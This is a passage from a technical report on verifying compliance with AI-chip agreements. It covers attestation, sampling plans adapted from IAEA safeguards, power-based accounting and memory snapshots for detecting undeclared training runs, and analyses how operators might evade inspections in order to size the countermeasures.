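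Attestation identifies the chip that answered but not its location. A substitute in the rack could forward the challenge to the real chip in another country and return the real answer. An inspector on site can prevent this by having the operator disconnect the rack from outside networks for the minute the check takes. Otherwise she can time the answer, which limits how far away the chip can be because no signal travels faster than light.

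IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that such timing checks would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald give a similar figure for the firmware alone, and add $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of trusted servers. They also warn that an operator could make a chip seem closer to a server than it is by routing traffic over faster private fibre.

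An inspector can help check that a chip is genuine by running a short test computation on it and measuring how it behaves. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measured how long each processing unit on a GPU took to reach different regions of its memory, which depends on the chip's physical layout. On an H200, the units split into two groups of 66, and reaching the other group's side of the memory took 31 clock cycles longer. A B200, which consists of two pieces of silicon joined together, split into two groups of 74, with a 30-cycle penalty. An older V100 showed no split. An operator who had replaced B200s with an older model would have to fake this pattern as well as the serial number.

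Measuring a whole device takes about 2.5 seconds, so testing all 100,000 chips would use less than three chip-days. The interruption would be a greater burden than the test time, because the probe fills most of the chip's memory and the operator would have to stop whatever was running.

Alpay and Alpay also used a version of the test to recognise individual chips. One GPU's pattern barely changed during six hours at full load, and a simple classifier always distinguished its processing units from those of a second GPU. But the two GPUs were different products with different numbers of units, which makes them easier to tell apart than two chips of the same model. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research by others for distinguishing chips of the same model, and they tested only five rented GPUs. Recognising a particular chip also requires an earlier measurement for comparison, which an inspector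 could take when the chip arrives. Alpay and Alpay did not try to prove that the firmware was intact, so the method provides no evidence about it.

**Removal for laboratory examination.** This is the slowest check. The time estimate assumes about an hour to take a chip out of its tray and 10 minutes to examine it. The check does not rely on data the chip reports about itself, and it can reveal a replica that has the correct label. Shavit points out that operators can take out the storage drives and ship the servers to a neutral location for examination, which may suit those who don't want foreign inspectors in their data halls.

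Chips still in boxes cannot answer a challenge, and timing checks don't work until someone installs and networks them. At the example facility, the spares in the storeroom form their own stratum, and the inspector should have a few of them installed and switched on. If 429 of 1,000 spares were replicas, a sample of six or seven would very probably include at least one.

### Random return requests

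Avellar and Grunewald propose return requests, which would order owners to ship randomly chosen chips to a US embassy or similar office so that examiners could inspect them without a visit. Owners would use an established courier, which makes it harder to send a chip from a forbidden place. BIS could lend owners replacement chips from a reserve while theirs were in transit. A late or missing chip, or one that showed tampering, would lead to an investigation or an on-site audit.

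The scheme fails if the staff who receive the chips only read labels. Avellar and Grunewald expect some owners to strip the identifier from one chip and attach it to another, or to send a replica with the right number. They propose training staff to spot both, and giving them secure storage and standard procedures. To limit the cost, they suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. The office would also need equipment to run the chip and challenge it, which is awkward when the manufacturer builds chips into a tray of four.

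They argue that returns would burden owners very little, because data centres already replace about 0.45% of their chips a year. This holds if BIS draws its requests from a whole country's stock. If owners of a million chips received 300 requests a year, they would return an extra 0.03% of their chips. Getting the same assurance about the example facility alone would take 300 requests a year to that facility, two-thirds as many as the 450 chips it already replaces. If 300 requests were sent every month, returns would outnumber ordinary replacements eight to one.

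### Dividing the sample among the checks

The inspector can sample a different number of chips for each check. For each way the operator might have cheated, she can choose the check that exposes it with the least effort and set the sample size for that check.

The table assumes that the operator has used one of these tricks on 1,000 chips. It also assumes, optimistically, that the named check always detects that trick.

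| What the operator has done | Check that exposes it | Chips checked | Chance of detection in one visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left slots empty or put in chips with the wrong numbers | Label | 299 | 95% |
| Installed replicas that do not work | Serial number from the running chip | 299 | 95% |
| Installed cheaper working chips that report false numbers | Attestation with the rack disconnected, or a test computation | 299 | 95% |
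| Altered the security hardware of genuine chips | Laboratory examination | 30 | 26% |

The first three checks can use the same 299 chips, so the technician slides out each tray only once. Examining all 299 in a laboratory would take about 350 hours more than the on-site checks, so only 30 of them, chosen at random, go to the laboratory. Ten visits with new samples would raise the chance of finding an altered chip from 26% to 95%, provided the altered chips stay in place.

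When two checks can both catch the same trick, the chances of missing it multiply:

β = (1 − q₁f)^n₁ × (1 − q₂f)^n₂

Suppose the operator has installed 1,000 imitation chips that pass the on-site checks nine times in ten but that the laboratory always recognises. If n₁ = 269 chips are checked only on site and n₂ = 30 are sent to the laboratory, the chance of finding none of the imitations is 0.999^269 × 0.99^30, or 57%.

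The inspector could fix this plan with more on-site checks or more laboratory examinations. Using on-site checks alone, she would need about 3,000 chips and, at the times assumed earlier, over 1,000 hours. Sending all 299 chips to the laboratory would take about 470 hours. The laboratory takes less time overall because the total depends on the time per chip divided by q, the share of imitations that a check recognises. An on-site check takes about 25 minutes and a laboratory examination about 95, including the time to open the tray and reach the chip. The laboratory therefore takes less time whenever the on-site check recognises fewer than about a quarter of the imitations.

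### How a chip proves which firmware it runs

A genuine chip may still be running altered firmware. The signed report that identifies the chip also contains evidence the chip collects at startup about its firmware.

According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an Nvidia chip first runs a small program that nobody can change after manufacture. This program loads the next piece of firmware and checks that it is authentic. The chip also takes measurements, which are hashes of its firmware and settings. Changing a single character of the firmware changes its hash. The chip combines some of these measurements with a secret stored in its circuits to produce the key that signs its reports.

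A report contains 64 measurements and the firmware and driver versions. The verifier looks up the file of reference values Nvidia has published for those versions, checks Nvidia's signature on it, and compares each measurement with the reference values. If any measurement falls outside the allowed values, the chip is not in its expected state.

According to Nvidia's *Introduction* to its reference service, the measurements cover the hardware configuration, the firmware, the state of the chip at start-up and during operation, and the small programs that the driver loads onto it. Nvidia creates the reference values when it builds each version. Its *Architecture Overview* describes two ways to compare the measurements with these values, through Nvidia's online service or with a verifier that runs locally.

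An operator outside the United States may object to the online service. Nvidia warns that its reference service collects users' IP addresses and the unique identities of their GPUs. Attesting a whole site that way could give an American company a fairly complete inventory of its GPUs. The inspector could avoid sending most of this information by using a local verifier and downloading the reference files in advance.

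A match shows that the firmware is a version Nvidia published, but not that the version complies with the agreement. If the agreement requires firmware that logs memory snapshots, as Shavit proposes, an operator could load an older version from before the requirement, and its measurements would still match Nvidia's reference values. Shavit therefore suggests chips that prevent a return to older versions. The agreement also needs its own list of permitted versions, because Nvidia revokes versions for its own reasons.

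Shavit also notes that, in an agreement between rival powers, a government may suspect that the chipmaker and the operator have colluded on firmware with a hidden way to turn logging off. Attestation cannot rule this out, because the altered version would be the official one. The suspicious government would have to examine the firmware itself.

### Why every chip can attest

Opening trays is slow, so the inspector opens only a few hundred. Chips can respond to attestation challenges at the same time, so software can test all 100,000 with little extra labour. Nvidia advertises its attestation tools as working "from a single GPU to a global fleet".

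Checking every chip removes the risk that a sample leaves out the noncompliant ones. If only one chip in the facility runs unapproved firmware, a sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including it, while a full check finds it with probability q. This matters most for strict limits, where the goal quantity is a few dozen chips and a physical sample would need thousands.

Physical access can undermine attestation, so clean results from all 100,000 chips do not prove that every chip is clean. But to pass attestation while running altered firmware, an operator must tamper with the hardware of every chip it misuses. The inspector can then sample chips for physical examination and needs to find only one that has been tampered with.

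Checking every chip also finds more mismatches with innocent causes. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists developer mode and unsupported versions among the possible causes, and a legitimate memory repair can make some genuine Hopper chips fail under older drivers. If one chip in 1,000 failed for reasons like these, an inspector checking 100,000 chips would have 100 cases to sort out.

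### Sites that run several versions

Large sites rarely update all their chips at once. An operator might try a new version in one hall first, or leave older firmware on racks that are partway through a long job. *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API*, a wiki page from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, shows that Nvidia keeps separate reference files for each driver and firmware version, including those for network cards and switches.

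The operator should declare the firmware version for each chip, and the inspector should treat each version as a stratum. A chip that reports an approved version other than its declared one is still a defect, because the operator may have installed an older version to avoid something the newer one records. Without a declaration for each chip, the inspector could confirm only that each chip runs some approved version.

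The inspector can stratify the physical sample by firmware version too, which lets her add checks only where she needs them. Suppose 70,000 chips run the newest version, 25,000 run the one before, and 5,000 run an old version that the agreement still permits. Planning for a loss of 1,000 chips in each stratum gives samples of 210, 75 and 15, for a total of 300, about the same as without strata. If the inspector trusts attestation less on the old version, and believes that her on-site check would recognise only half of the altered chips there, she can double that sample to 30. This adds 15 checks, whereas doubling the sample across the whole site would add 300.

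### What a check today says about last month

The attestation describes the chip only at the moment it answers. An operator could run altered firmware for three weeks, restart the chips with the approved version when inspectors announce a visit, and pass every test. Even two hours' notice might be enough, because software can restart many chips at once. Shavit considers a milder case, in which the operator delays a required update until shortly before the inspection, and proposes that chips also attest remotely at earlier dates.

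Those earlier checks can be done on a random sample of chips and take few resources. Suppose the operator loads altered firmware on 429 chips for three days. If the inspectorate's server challenges 250 randomly chosen chips a day at unpredictable times, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 750 challenges reaches an altered chip. The deadline for an answer has to be shorter than the time a chip needs to restart, or the operator could restore the approved firmware before replying. The operator could also ignore a challenge and claim that the chip had broken down. But the example facility has only a little more than one genuine breakdown a day, so a few dozen chips failing to answer in a week would be hard to explain.

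If an operator refuses a permanent connection to a foreign server, as some would, the chip itself has to keep a record. For example, each time it starts, it could add an entry with the measurements of the firmware it loaded, in memory that the operator cannot rewrite. The inspector would read the entries during her visit and compare them with the operator's maintenance log. A missing entry would be as suspicious as a wrong one. Without such a record, even careful testing of the chip during the visit gives no evidence about the weeks before it.

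### Looking for tampering

Tampering with a chip usually leaves damage that is hard to hide, and Shavit suggests adding packaging that shows when someone has opened it. Unlike a firmware setting, the damage lasts, so an inspector who arrives after a forbidden run has ended may still find it.

The inspector should draw the chips for this examination only after every chip has attested. If the operator knew the selection earlier, it could replace those chips with untouched ones.

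If the operator has tampered with 429 chips, an inspector needs to examine 695 thoroughly to have a 95% chance of finding one in a single visit. Examining 30 per visit gives a 12% chance, so monthly visits would take two years to reach 95%. If she also looks quickly at the packaging of the other 269 chips in the sample, and can recognise half of the altered chips that way, the chance per visit rises to 51%. Five such visits would reach 95%, provided she does not make the same mistakes about the packaging every time.

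The easiest way for an operator to avoid detection would be to remove the altered chips as "faulty" before anyone examines them. Failed chips should therefore stay on the sampling list until an inspector has seen them, just as the draft treaty keeps a broken chip on the register until inspectors certify its destruction. About 37 chips fail each month in the example facility. At 10 minutes each, one inspector could examine them all in a little over six hours.

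## Sampling measured quantities such as power and chip counts per rack

An operator who wants to divert 1,000 chips can take a few from each of many racks, so that a quick test of any one rack shows nothing unusual. The IAEA has the same problem with containers that a diverter has only partly emptied, so it uses a rough instrument on many items and a precise one on a few.

### Medium-sized losses

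The 1982 IAEA manual describes the rough test with a single number, γ (gamma), the largest share of an item that can be missing without the test detecting it. An inspector who tips a container would notice if it were more than half empty, so γ is 0.5. For an instrument that gives a reading, the manual suggests setting γ to four times the standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings scatter. A 5% standard deviation gives γ = 0.2.

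A diverter who knows γ will take just that share from each item. To collect the goal amount M from items that hold x each, he has to falsify M/(γx) items instead of M/x. More defects are easier to find, so the precise test needs a smaller sample:

n = N(1 − β^(γx/M)), rounded up

Jaech's *Sample Size Determination for the Variables Tester in the Attributes Mode* sets out the basis for this formula. In the manual's fuel plant, where γ = 0.2, a diverter can take only 4 kg from each 20 kg item and still pass the rough test, so he has to falsify 375 items instead of 75. The precise sample is then 96 instead of 470.

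The inspector still needs the 470 rough tests, because 96 measurements would often miss a diverter who emptied 75 items. If both samples use the same β, the overall chance of a miss stays at β however the diverter divides the goal amount between large and medium losses. A higher β in one stratum can lower the chance of detection. Suppose a diverter takes 60% of the goal amount through large and medium losses. With β = 0.05 throughout, the inspector has an 83% chance of detection. If she planned the rough test in one stratum for β = 0.5 and he takes the full 60% there, her chance falls to 34%.

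### Partly emptied racks

In the example facility, the rough test could be a power reading on every rack. Suppose it reveals any shortfall above 20% of a rack's chips. The operator can then remove at most 14 of the 72, and has to touch 72 racks to gain 1,000 chips. If the inspector counts every chip in 56 randomly chosen racks, she has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 72. (The manual's formula gives 59, because it lets the operator take 14.4 chips from each rack.)

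A better rough test reduces the number of careful counts:

| Largest shortfall the power reading can miss | Most chips taken per rack | Racks touched to gain 1,000 chips | Racks to count for 1,000 chips | Racks to count for 429 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 | 28 | 140 | 306 |
| 20% | 14 | 72 | 56 | 127 |
| 10% | 7 | 143 | 28 | 65 |
| 5% | 3 | 334 | 11 | 28 |

A 20% shortfall in power differs slightly from a 20% shortfall in chips, because a rack's switches keep drawing power when chips are removed. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) subtracts an assumed 15.3 kW for the switches from the 135 kW design power of a GB300 rack to get 1.66 kW per chip, including its share of the tray's other parts. A 20% drop in rack power is 27 kW, the power used by about 16 chips. An operator who took 16 chips from each rack would need only 63 racks,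 and the inspector would have to count 64.

Counting the chips in 56 racks by hand would take about 336 hours, at 20 minutes for each of the 1,008 trays. Sliding out trays to check 300 random chips takes about 100 hours and gives the same 95% chance of detecting the loss, however thinly the operator spreads it across racks. Rack counts are therefore worthwhile only if they are quick. An inspector could speed them up by disconnecting each sampled rack from outside networks and having all its chips answer an attestation challenge at once. She would then have to disconnect 56 racks instead of 1,389.

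The manual cautiously assumes that the rough test never reveals a loss smaller than γ. If each power reading had a purely random error of 5%, a rack missing 14 chips would have about a 29% chance of falling below the 20% line, and among 72 such racks, at least one almost certainly would. The inspector should not count on this, because an operator who knows which meters read high could take chips from those racks.

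The operator could also replace the missing chips with electric heaters. If the heaters could hide the loss of any number of chips, the operator could strip 14 racks completely, and 56 careful counts would have only a 44% chance of including at least one of them. A better rough test than power alone would be to disconnect a rack and time an agreed calculation shared among all its chips. A rack with 58 working chips would take about 24% longer than a full rack, and heaters would not shorten that time.

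### Adding up small differences

An operator could take one chip from each of 1,000 racks, which lowers each rack's power by 1.2%. No practical power meter would show that in a single rack, but the losses add up over the whole site. The manual's test for this case uses the difference statistic, D. The inspector subtracts her own measurement from the operator's declared value for each sampled item, averages the differences and multiplies by the number of items in the stratum:

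D = N × average of (declared value − measured value)

If there are several strata, the inspector combines their totals. According to the manual, D is the best possible statistic when the operator has falsified every item by the same amount.

In a mathematically identical example from the manual, a shipper and a receiver each measure the same 22 cylinders of enriched uranium. Their measurements differ by about half a pound of uranium-235 or less per cylinder. The receiver's total is 3.48 pounds higher, out of about 2,116 pounds. The standard deviation of that difference is 3.82 pounds, so measurement error alone could easily explain it.

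The manual also shows where the 3.82 pounds comes from. Errors that affected all 22 cylinders alike, such as a miscalibrated scale, account for 59% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). Errors in weighing individual cylinders account for less than half of one per cent, so weighing each cylinder more carefully would have made almost no difference. The remainder comes from laboratory analyses that several cylinders shared.

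### Why more measurements stop helping

A random error differs from one reading to the next, so readings that are too high tend to offset others that are too low. With n readings, the random error of the average falls in proportion to 1/√n. A systematic error pushes every reading the same way and does not shrink. For a shared error of σₛ and a random error of σᵣ per reading, the standard deviation of the average is:

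√(σᵣ²/n + σₛ²)

Unlike a check for missing chips, this test can raise a false alarm at an honest site, so the inspector has to choose how often she will accept that. The table allows a 5% chance. It assumes GB300 racks, 1,000 chips missing thinly across the site (0.89% of its rack power) and a random error of 5% in each reading:

| Racks measured | No systematic error | Systematic error of 0.5% | Systematic error of 1% |
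|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22% | 20% | 15% |
| 100 | 55% | 35% | 20% |
| 400 | 97% | 48% | 22% |
| All 1,389 | over 99.9% | 53% | 22% |

With a systematic error of 1%, measuring every rack gives hardly a better chance of detection than measuring 100. Even unlimited readings could not raise the last two columns above 55% and 22%. The ceiling is:

highest detection probability = Φ(M/σₛ − 1.645)

M is the goal quantity in the same units as σₛ, Φ(z) is the share of the standard normal distribution below z, and 1.645 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate. A 95% chance of detection requires M to be at least 3.3 times σₛ. At the example facility, the systematic error would have to be below 0.27% of rack power to detect the loss of 1,000 chips, and below 0.12% to detect the loss of 429.

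The manual has an example on each side of this line. At the uranium fuel plant, the goal amount of 1,500 kg is about five times the systematic error, and about 40 measurements over the whole plant are enough for a 95% chance of detection. At a plant that makes fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium, the goal amount is 8 kg and the systematic error is 4.9 kg. According to the manual, the chance of detection there stays at about 50% even with very large samples, and the manual settles on 240 measurements.

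The inspector can reduce the calibration error that causes the ceiling by using several instruments, each with its own error. In the fuel plant, sending samples to four laboratories instead of one cuts one part of the error variance by more than half. If she measured equal shares of the example facility with 16 independently calibrated meters, each with a 1% error, their combined error would be 0.25%, and her chance of detecting the loss of 1,000 chips would rise from 22% to 93%. This works only if the meters' errors are independent, which they would not be if one laboratory calibrated them all against the same faulty reference.

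*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic error of this kind at a 150 MW Meta site with 83,000 GB200 chips. The power supplies in the racks consistently overstate how much power the racks use, so Meta corrects their readings with sensors on the panels that feed several racks. An inspector who relied on the uncorrected readings would miss shortfalls, because an overstatement of 0.9% is enough to hide 1,000 missing chips.

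GPUs' own power readings are no better a foundation. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) cite Nvidia documentation for an error of ±5%. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) traced the published ±5% to much older GPU generations and found no accuracy specification for the energy counter on the A100 they tested. The inspector also receives these readings through the operator's software.

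### Testing each rack and the total

Some IAEA sampling plans compare the difference between each item's declared and measured values with a threshold and investigate any item that exceeds it. *Optimal Tests for Verification Sampling Plans* (Krieger and Avenhaus, 2019) compares this approach with testing only the sum of the differences and with using both tests. Because the summed test is better at finding small biases, the related paper *The effectiveness of sampling plans* examines whether using both tests would let inspectors take fewer samples and still reach the required detection probability.

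The example facility shows why both tests matter. Suppose the inspector measures the power of 100 random racks, with a 5% random error, no systematic error and a 5% overall chance of a false alarm. When she uses both tests, each gets half of that 5%:

| How the operator takes about 1,000 chips | Each rack judged separately | Summed test only | Both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip from each of 1,000 racks | 10% | 55% | about 45% |
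| 14 chips from each of 72 racks | 95% | 54% | over 90% |

An operator who knew that the inspector used only one test would choose the pattern that test detects poorly. Using both tests makes her somewhat less likely to detect the thin loss, but removes the worst case. The manual also covers more than one kind of loss. It calculates one sample size for medium losses and another for small ones, then uses the larger in each stratum. In the fuel plant's largest stratum, the sizes are 96 for medium losses and 8 for small ones, so the inspector makes 96 precise measurements.

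The operator can also weaken the summed test by taking unequal amounts, because the result then depends more on which racks the inspector samples. The manual allows for this with a "variance inflation factor", usually 4, which multiplies the random part of the variance. In one version of the fuel-plant calculation, the factor raises the sample from 15 measurements to 37. Sanborn objects that planners cannot sensibly fix a number that the diverter controls, and describes a way to calculate the smallest sample that would detect this tactic.

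### Comparing power with declared chips

Scher and Thiergart propose "power accounting", in which inspectors look for undeclared chips by comparing the power a data centre should use with the power it does use. Lower use than expected could equally point to missing chips. Inspectors would need to know the expected figure to within a fraction of a per cent, which is difficult.

The manufacturer's rating is a poor guide to the power a server draws. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) reports that servers rated at 10.2 kW drew about 2.5 kW while starting a job and 5.8 kW while training an image classifier. The highest average for any job was 7.79 kW, while training a language model. If the inspector used the rating as her expected figure, a complete site running that job would appear to be missing 24% of its chips. If she used 7.79 kW, a complete site training image classifiers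 would appear to be missing 26%.

Inference, the running of finished models, also draws less power than training. Vercellino and colleagues cite a study of cloud data centres in which peak power was about 3% below the maximum rating during training and about 21% below it during inference. Switching from training to inference could therefore lower a site's peak power by nearly a fifth without removing any chips.

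Chip counts are similarly hard to infer from power in newer racks. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) gives a range of 190 to 230 kW for a Vera Rubin rack. The 40 kW difference is about the power of 15 chips, at the 2.63 kW per chip estimated in the optical-switching paper. An inspector who knew only a rack's power and this range could not tell whether a fifth of its chips were missing.

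The inspector can remove much of this variation by having the operator run the same calculation on every rack while she reads the meters. The example facility would lose about 4,200 chip-days if normal work stopped for an hour. In the H100 measurements, servers working on the same job drew nearly the same power, which is encouraging for this method. A rack that stood out from its neighbours would be worth opening. The comparison would not expose an operator who had taken one chip from every rack, because all the power readings would be equally low.

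The operator could also change how much power each chip uses. Meta's engineers found that limiting each chip to 80% of its 1,200 W maximum and installing more chips gave the most computing from a fixed power supply. An operator who declared 100,000 GB200 chips running at 1,200 W but secretly applied that limit would free 24 MW, enough for about 17,000 undeclared chips at the same limit. The site's total power would still match the declaration, so the inspector needs to check the power limit as well as the meter.

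Estimating the chip count from the whole site's electricity adds further errors. Dividing Meta's 150 MW by 1.67 kW per chip, the figure implied by a GB200 rack's design power, gives 90,000 chips, 7,000 more than are there. The site also powers cooling, storage and ordinary servers. Meta plans for cooling and other mechanical systems to take about a tenth of the load, and demand for cooling rises in summer. If the inspector's estimate of the mechanical load were off by 10%, the error would be larger than the power of 1,000 chips. Meters on the racks or their panels avoid most of these errors.

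A meter on the grid connection can miss power because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, an operator can generate its own electricity. They add that monitoring the supply requires the utility's cooperation, and they see power monitoring as a complement to satellite and aerial surveillance for finding hidden sites. An inspector inside a declared site is better placed because she can trace every cable and generator that feeds the halls.

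### Comparing power with declared chip-days

A limit on computing work raises the same problem, except that the inspector checks declared chip-days instead of declared chips. Baker and colleagues suggest counting chip-hours with electricity meters on the unit that supplies each server, and protecting the meters with tamper-evident packaging and cameras. Undeclared work would make the chips draw more power than the declared jobs explain, so the inspector would use the summed test to look for excess power.

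A run of 10²⁵ operations uses 38,600 chip-days, or 0.43% of the chip-days available at the example facility over 90 days. Even if energy use were strictly proportional to chip-days, a systematic error of 0.5% would limit the chance of detecting the run to about 22%.

Energy use is not strictly proportional to computing work. Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy an A100 uses per operation varied about 25-fold across number formats and the values being multiplied, and twofold within the 16-bit format alone. An operator can therefore run declared work with little energy, let the inspector assume that it took more, and use the difference for hidden work.

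The researchers calculated that a perfect power meter would leave room for hidden computing worth up to 1.16 times the machine's capacity for declared work, if the inspector also knew the declared number format. The limit can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. In a test, they hid work worth 0.41 of capacity by matching the energy use of an honest run. That work used 8-bit integers, which they do not consider viable for training a frontier model. If hidden work has to use the 16-bit format, the upper limit falls to 0.66.

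The limit falls to 0.059 if the inspector also re-runs the declared work on her own hardware, she knows the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran, and the hidden work resembles one of two AI workloads that Kimpson and colleagues measured. No method available today can establish the clock speed. If the same fraction applied across the example facility, the operator could still hide about 530,000 chip-days in 90 days, nearly 14 times what a run of 10²⁵ operations needs. This figure only indicates the scale, because they tested one GPU model and did not do the calculation for a whole facility. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) use different information, the pattern of power use over time, to recognise the type of work.

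Baker and colleagues also object that, even with a perfect count of chip-hours, an operator can declare a job truthfully but run it more efficiently than the inspector assumes, and use the time saved for something else. Suppose the inspector assumes that declared jobs use 40% of each chip's full speed, and the operator achieves 41%. Over 90 days, the example facility would gain about 220,000 chip-days for undeclared work, more than twice the 94,000 or so needed for a run of 10²⁵ operations at that efficiency.

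## Checking what the chips have been computing

Every declared chip in a facility can be in its slot and running the declared firmware even if the chips were earlier used for forbidden work. A training run may end long before the inspector arrives, so she needs to sample chip-days instead of chips.

Sampling over time would remove a difficulty with the visits described earlier, whose chance of catching a run depended on how the operator spread it across chips and days. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 38,600 of the example facility's 9 million chip-days in a quarter, or 0.43%, whether it uses 429 chips for 90 days or every chip for nine hours. If the inspector could check 700 random moments, each on a random chip, she would have a 95% chance of catching the run in either case. But she can check a past moment only if something recorded what the chip was doing then. That record can come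 from the chip, the operator's files or an instrument attached to the hardware.

### Snapshots of a chip's memory

Shavit proposed in 2023 that the chips themselves keep a record of the weights they train. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip in a training run holds a share of the weights and updates them at every step. At random moments, on average once in ten days, the firmware would freeze the chip, copy its share of the weights to the operator's storage and save a hash of the copy, either in memory that only the firmware can write or on a server that the inspector trusts. The hash reveals nothing about the model, but it lets the inspector detect whether the operator later produces a different copy. The moments have to be random because an operator who knew them in advance could load harmless weights just beforehand.

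An inspector can learn little from part of a model's weights alone, so for every hash the operator must also supply the history of the run that produced the weights: the settings, the training data in order, and the intermediate states saved during the run. Small runs need a history too, because without one the inspector cannot tell whether the weights belonged to a small model or a large one. An operator that cannot account for a hash fails the inspection.

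Snapshots slow training because chips that train together have to wait for each other. In a run on 10,000 chips, one snapshot per chip every ten days on average means an interruption every 86 seconds. If each one held up the whole run for a second, the run would lose about 1% of its time. Taking snapshots a tenth as often would cut that loss, but only 26% of the chips would save one in a month, compared with 95%, so the inspector would have to check 3.7 times as many chips.

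### Shavit's formula

The formula gives the number of chips to check in each round of inspections:

s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC))(1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ/T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Shavit's table |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to check in each round | The result |
| p | Detection probability | 90% |
| H | Size of the run, in operations | Several |
| a | Operations one chip performs in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ (an H100) |
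| T | Length of the run, in days | 30 |
| C | Chips the operator owns | 1,000 to 10 million |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tₘ | Days between rounds | 30 |

The run needs at least H/(aT) chips, so a randomly chosen chip took part in it with probability H/(aTC). Snapshots come at random at a rate of f a day, so a chip saves at least one in Tₘ days with probability 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ). Multiplying the two probabilities gives x, the chance that a single check finds a chip that was in the run and has a snapshot showing that it was. A round of s checks finds nothing with probability (1 − x)^s. A run of T days lasts through T/Tₘ rounds, so all of them find nothing with probability (1 − x)^(sT/Tₘ). Setting that equal to 1 − p and solving for s gives the formula.

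The last step in Shavit's appendix incorrectly gives the overall chance of detection as (1 − pₙ)^(T/Tₘ), where pₙ is the chance that one round finds nothing. That is the chance that every round succeeds, but the inspector needs only one success, so the correct expression is 1 − pₙ^(T/Tₘ). With three rounds that each have a 40% chance of detection, the printed expression gives 6% and the correct one 78%. The next line of the appendix uses the correct form, so the error does not affect the formula.

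Some of the numbers in his table need correcting. The figures below are for an owner of 100,000 H100s, with a 30-day run and 30 days between rounds. The last two rows are for models he projected from scaling trends.

| Run | Operations | H100s needed | Checks a year, as printed | Checks a year, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 121 | 24,300 | 24,300 |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 988 | 2,980 | 2,970 |
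| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 3,820 | 771 | 758 |
| Chinchilla-1T | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 49,000 | 60 | 45 |

The printed figures match a shortcut that replaces ln(1 − x) with −x. The shortcut is accurate when the run uses a small share of the owner's chips, but inaccurate when it uses half of them. The error is on the safe side, since it leads to too many checks. The inspector cannot check 3.7 chips a month, so she would check four, or about 49 a year.

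The GPT-3 row shows that a low threshold requires many checks. To catch a run of that size, the inspector would have to check a number of chips equal to a quarter of the owner's total every year.

Because Shavit counts only snapshots taken after a run has passed the planned limit, an inspector who wants to catch runs of 10²⁵ operations in total has to put half that figure into the formula. If the second half of the run lasted 30 days, she would need 489 checks a month at the example facility, with its faster chips, for a 95% chance of detection.

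### Stretching a run or squeezing it

An operator gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because the inspector gets more rounds in which to pick one of those chips. If an inspector plans for a 90% chance of catching a 30-day run of 10²⁵ operations at the example facility, stretching the run cannot lower that chance below 89.8%.

Shavit's 5% limit on this gain holds for runs that use up to a fifth of the owner's chips. Operators gain more by stretching bigger runs. A plan with a 90% chance of catching the Chinchilla-1T run, which uses half the chips for a month, has about an 82% chance if the operator spreads the run over a year. Few operators would accept an elevenfold delay for that reduction in the chance of being caught.

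An operator who uses more chips for less time makes a run easier to detect. The total chip time stays the same, so the number of snapshots does too, but they are spread over more chips with fewer repeats on each, and a random check is more likely to find one. The table compares the visits described earlier, in which the inspector could see a run only while it lasted, with a single visit after it has ended. Each visit covers 232 chips, and only snapshots from the second half of the run count.

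| Length of a run of 10²⁵ operations | Chips used | Three visits, no records | One later visit, with snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 429 | 95% | 63% |
| 30 days | 1,286 | 68% | 90% |
| 10 days | 3,858 | 30% | 97% |
| A little over 9 hours | 100,000 | 1% | 99% |

The short runs an inspector would almost certainly have missed become the easiest to catch. All of this depends on the firmware, so the inspector also has to examine the chips for tampering.

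### From formula to inspectorate

The same calculation gives Shavit's estimate that 232 inspectors would be needed for 10 million chips, more than five times the world stock in 2022. The inspectors would make 232,000 checks a year, or 1,000 each. That is about four per working day, which fits the 95 minutes assumed earlier for opening a tray, removing a chip and examining it. The estimate leaves out the people and computers needed to check the training histories, which may be the larger job.

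Parts of this 2023 design now exist. Recent Nvidia chips run signed firmware and can attest to it, and several research groups have built working systems for re-running parts of a training run. The snapshots are further behind, and Ansari's April 2026 review still describes them as Shavit's proposal. Nvidia once used restrictive firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs, but finding a model's weights in memory is harder. Programs store them in different places, so the firmware would have to log the program as well, or the operator would have to certify in advance where its code keeps them.

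Chips without suitable firmware need a recorder outside the chip. Baker and colleagues considered devices that tap the network cables between servers. The traffic would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds or less, so the devices would have to save random samples of it or process it on the spot. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes tapping the link between the cluster and the outside world, which carries much less traffic. Its gateway device is so far only a schematic design.

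### Re-running parts of a declared job

From a snapshot or a job log, the inspector learns which run the operator says a chip was working on. She must then check whether that run happened as declared. Repeating it in full would take as much computation as the original and would not settle the matter. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honestly conducted runs that start from different random weights end in different but equally valid models. She can instead repeat short stretches. A few training steps from a saved state, on a known sequence of data, should lead to the next saved state, apart from tiny rounding differences.

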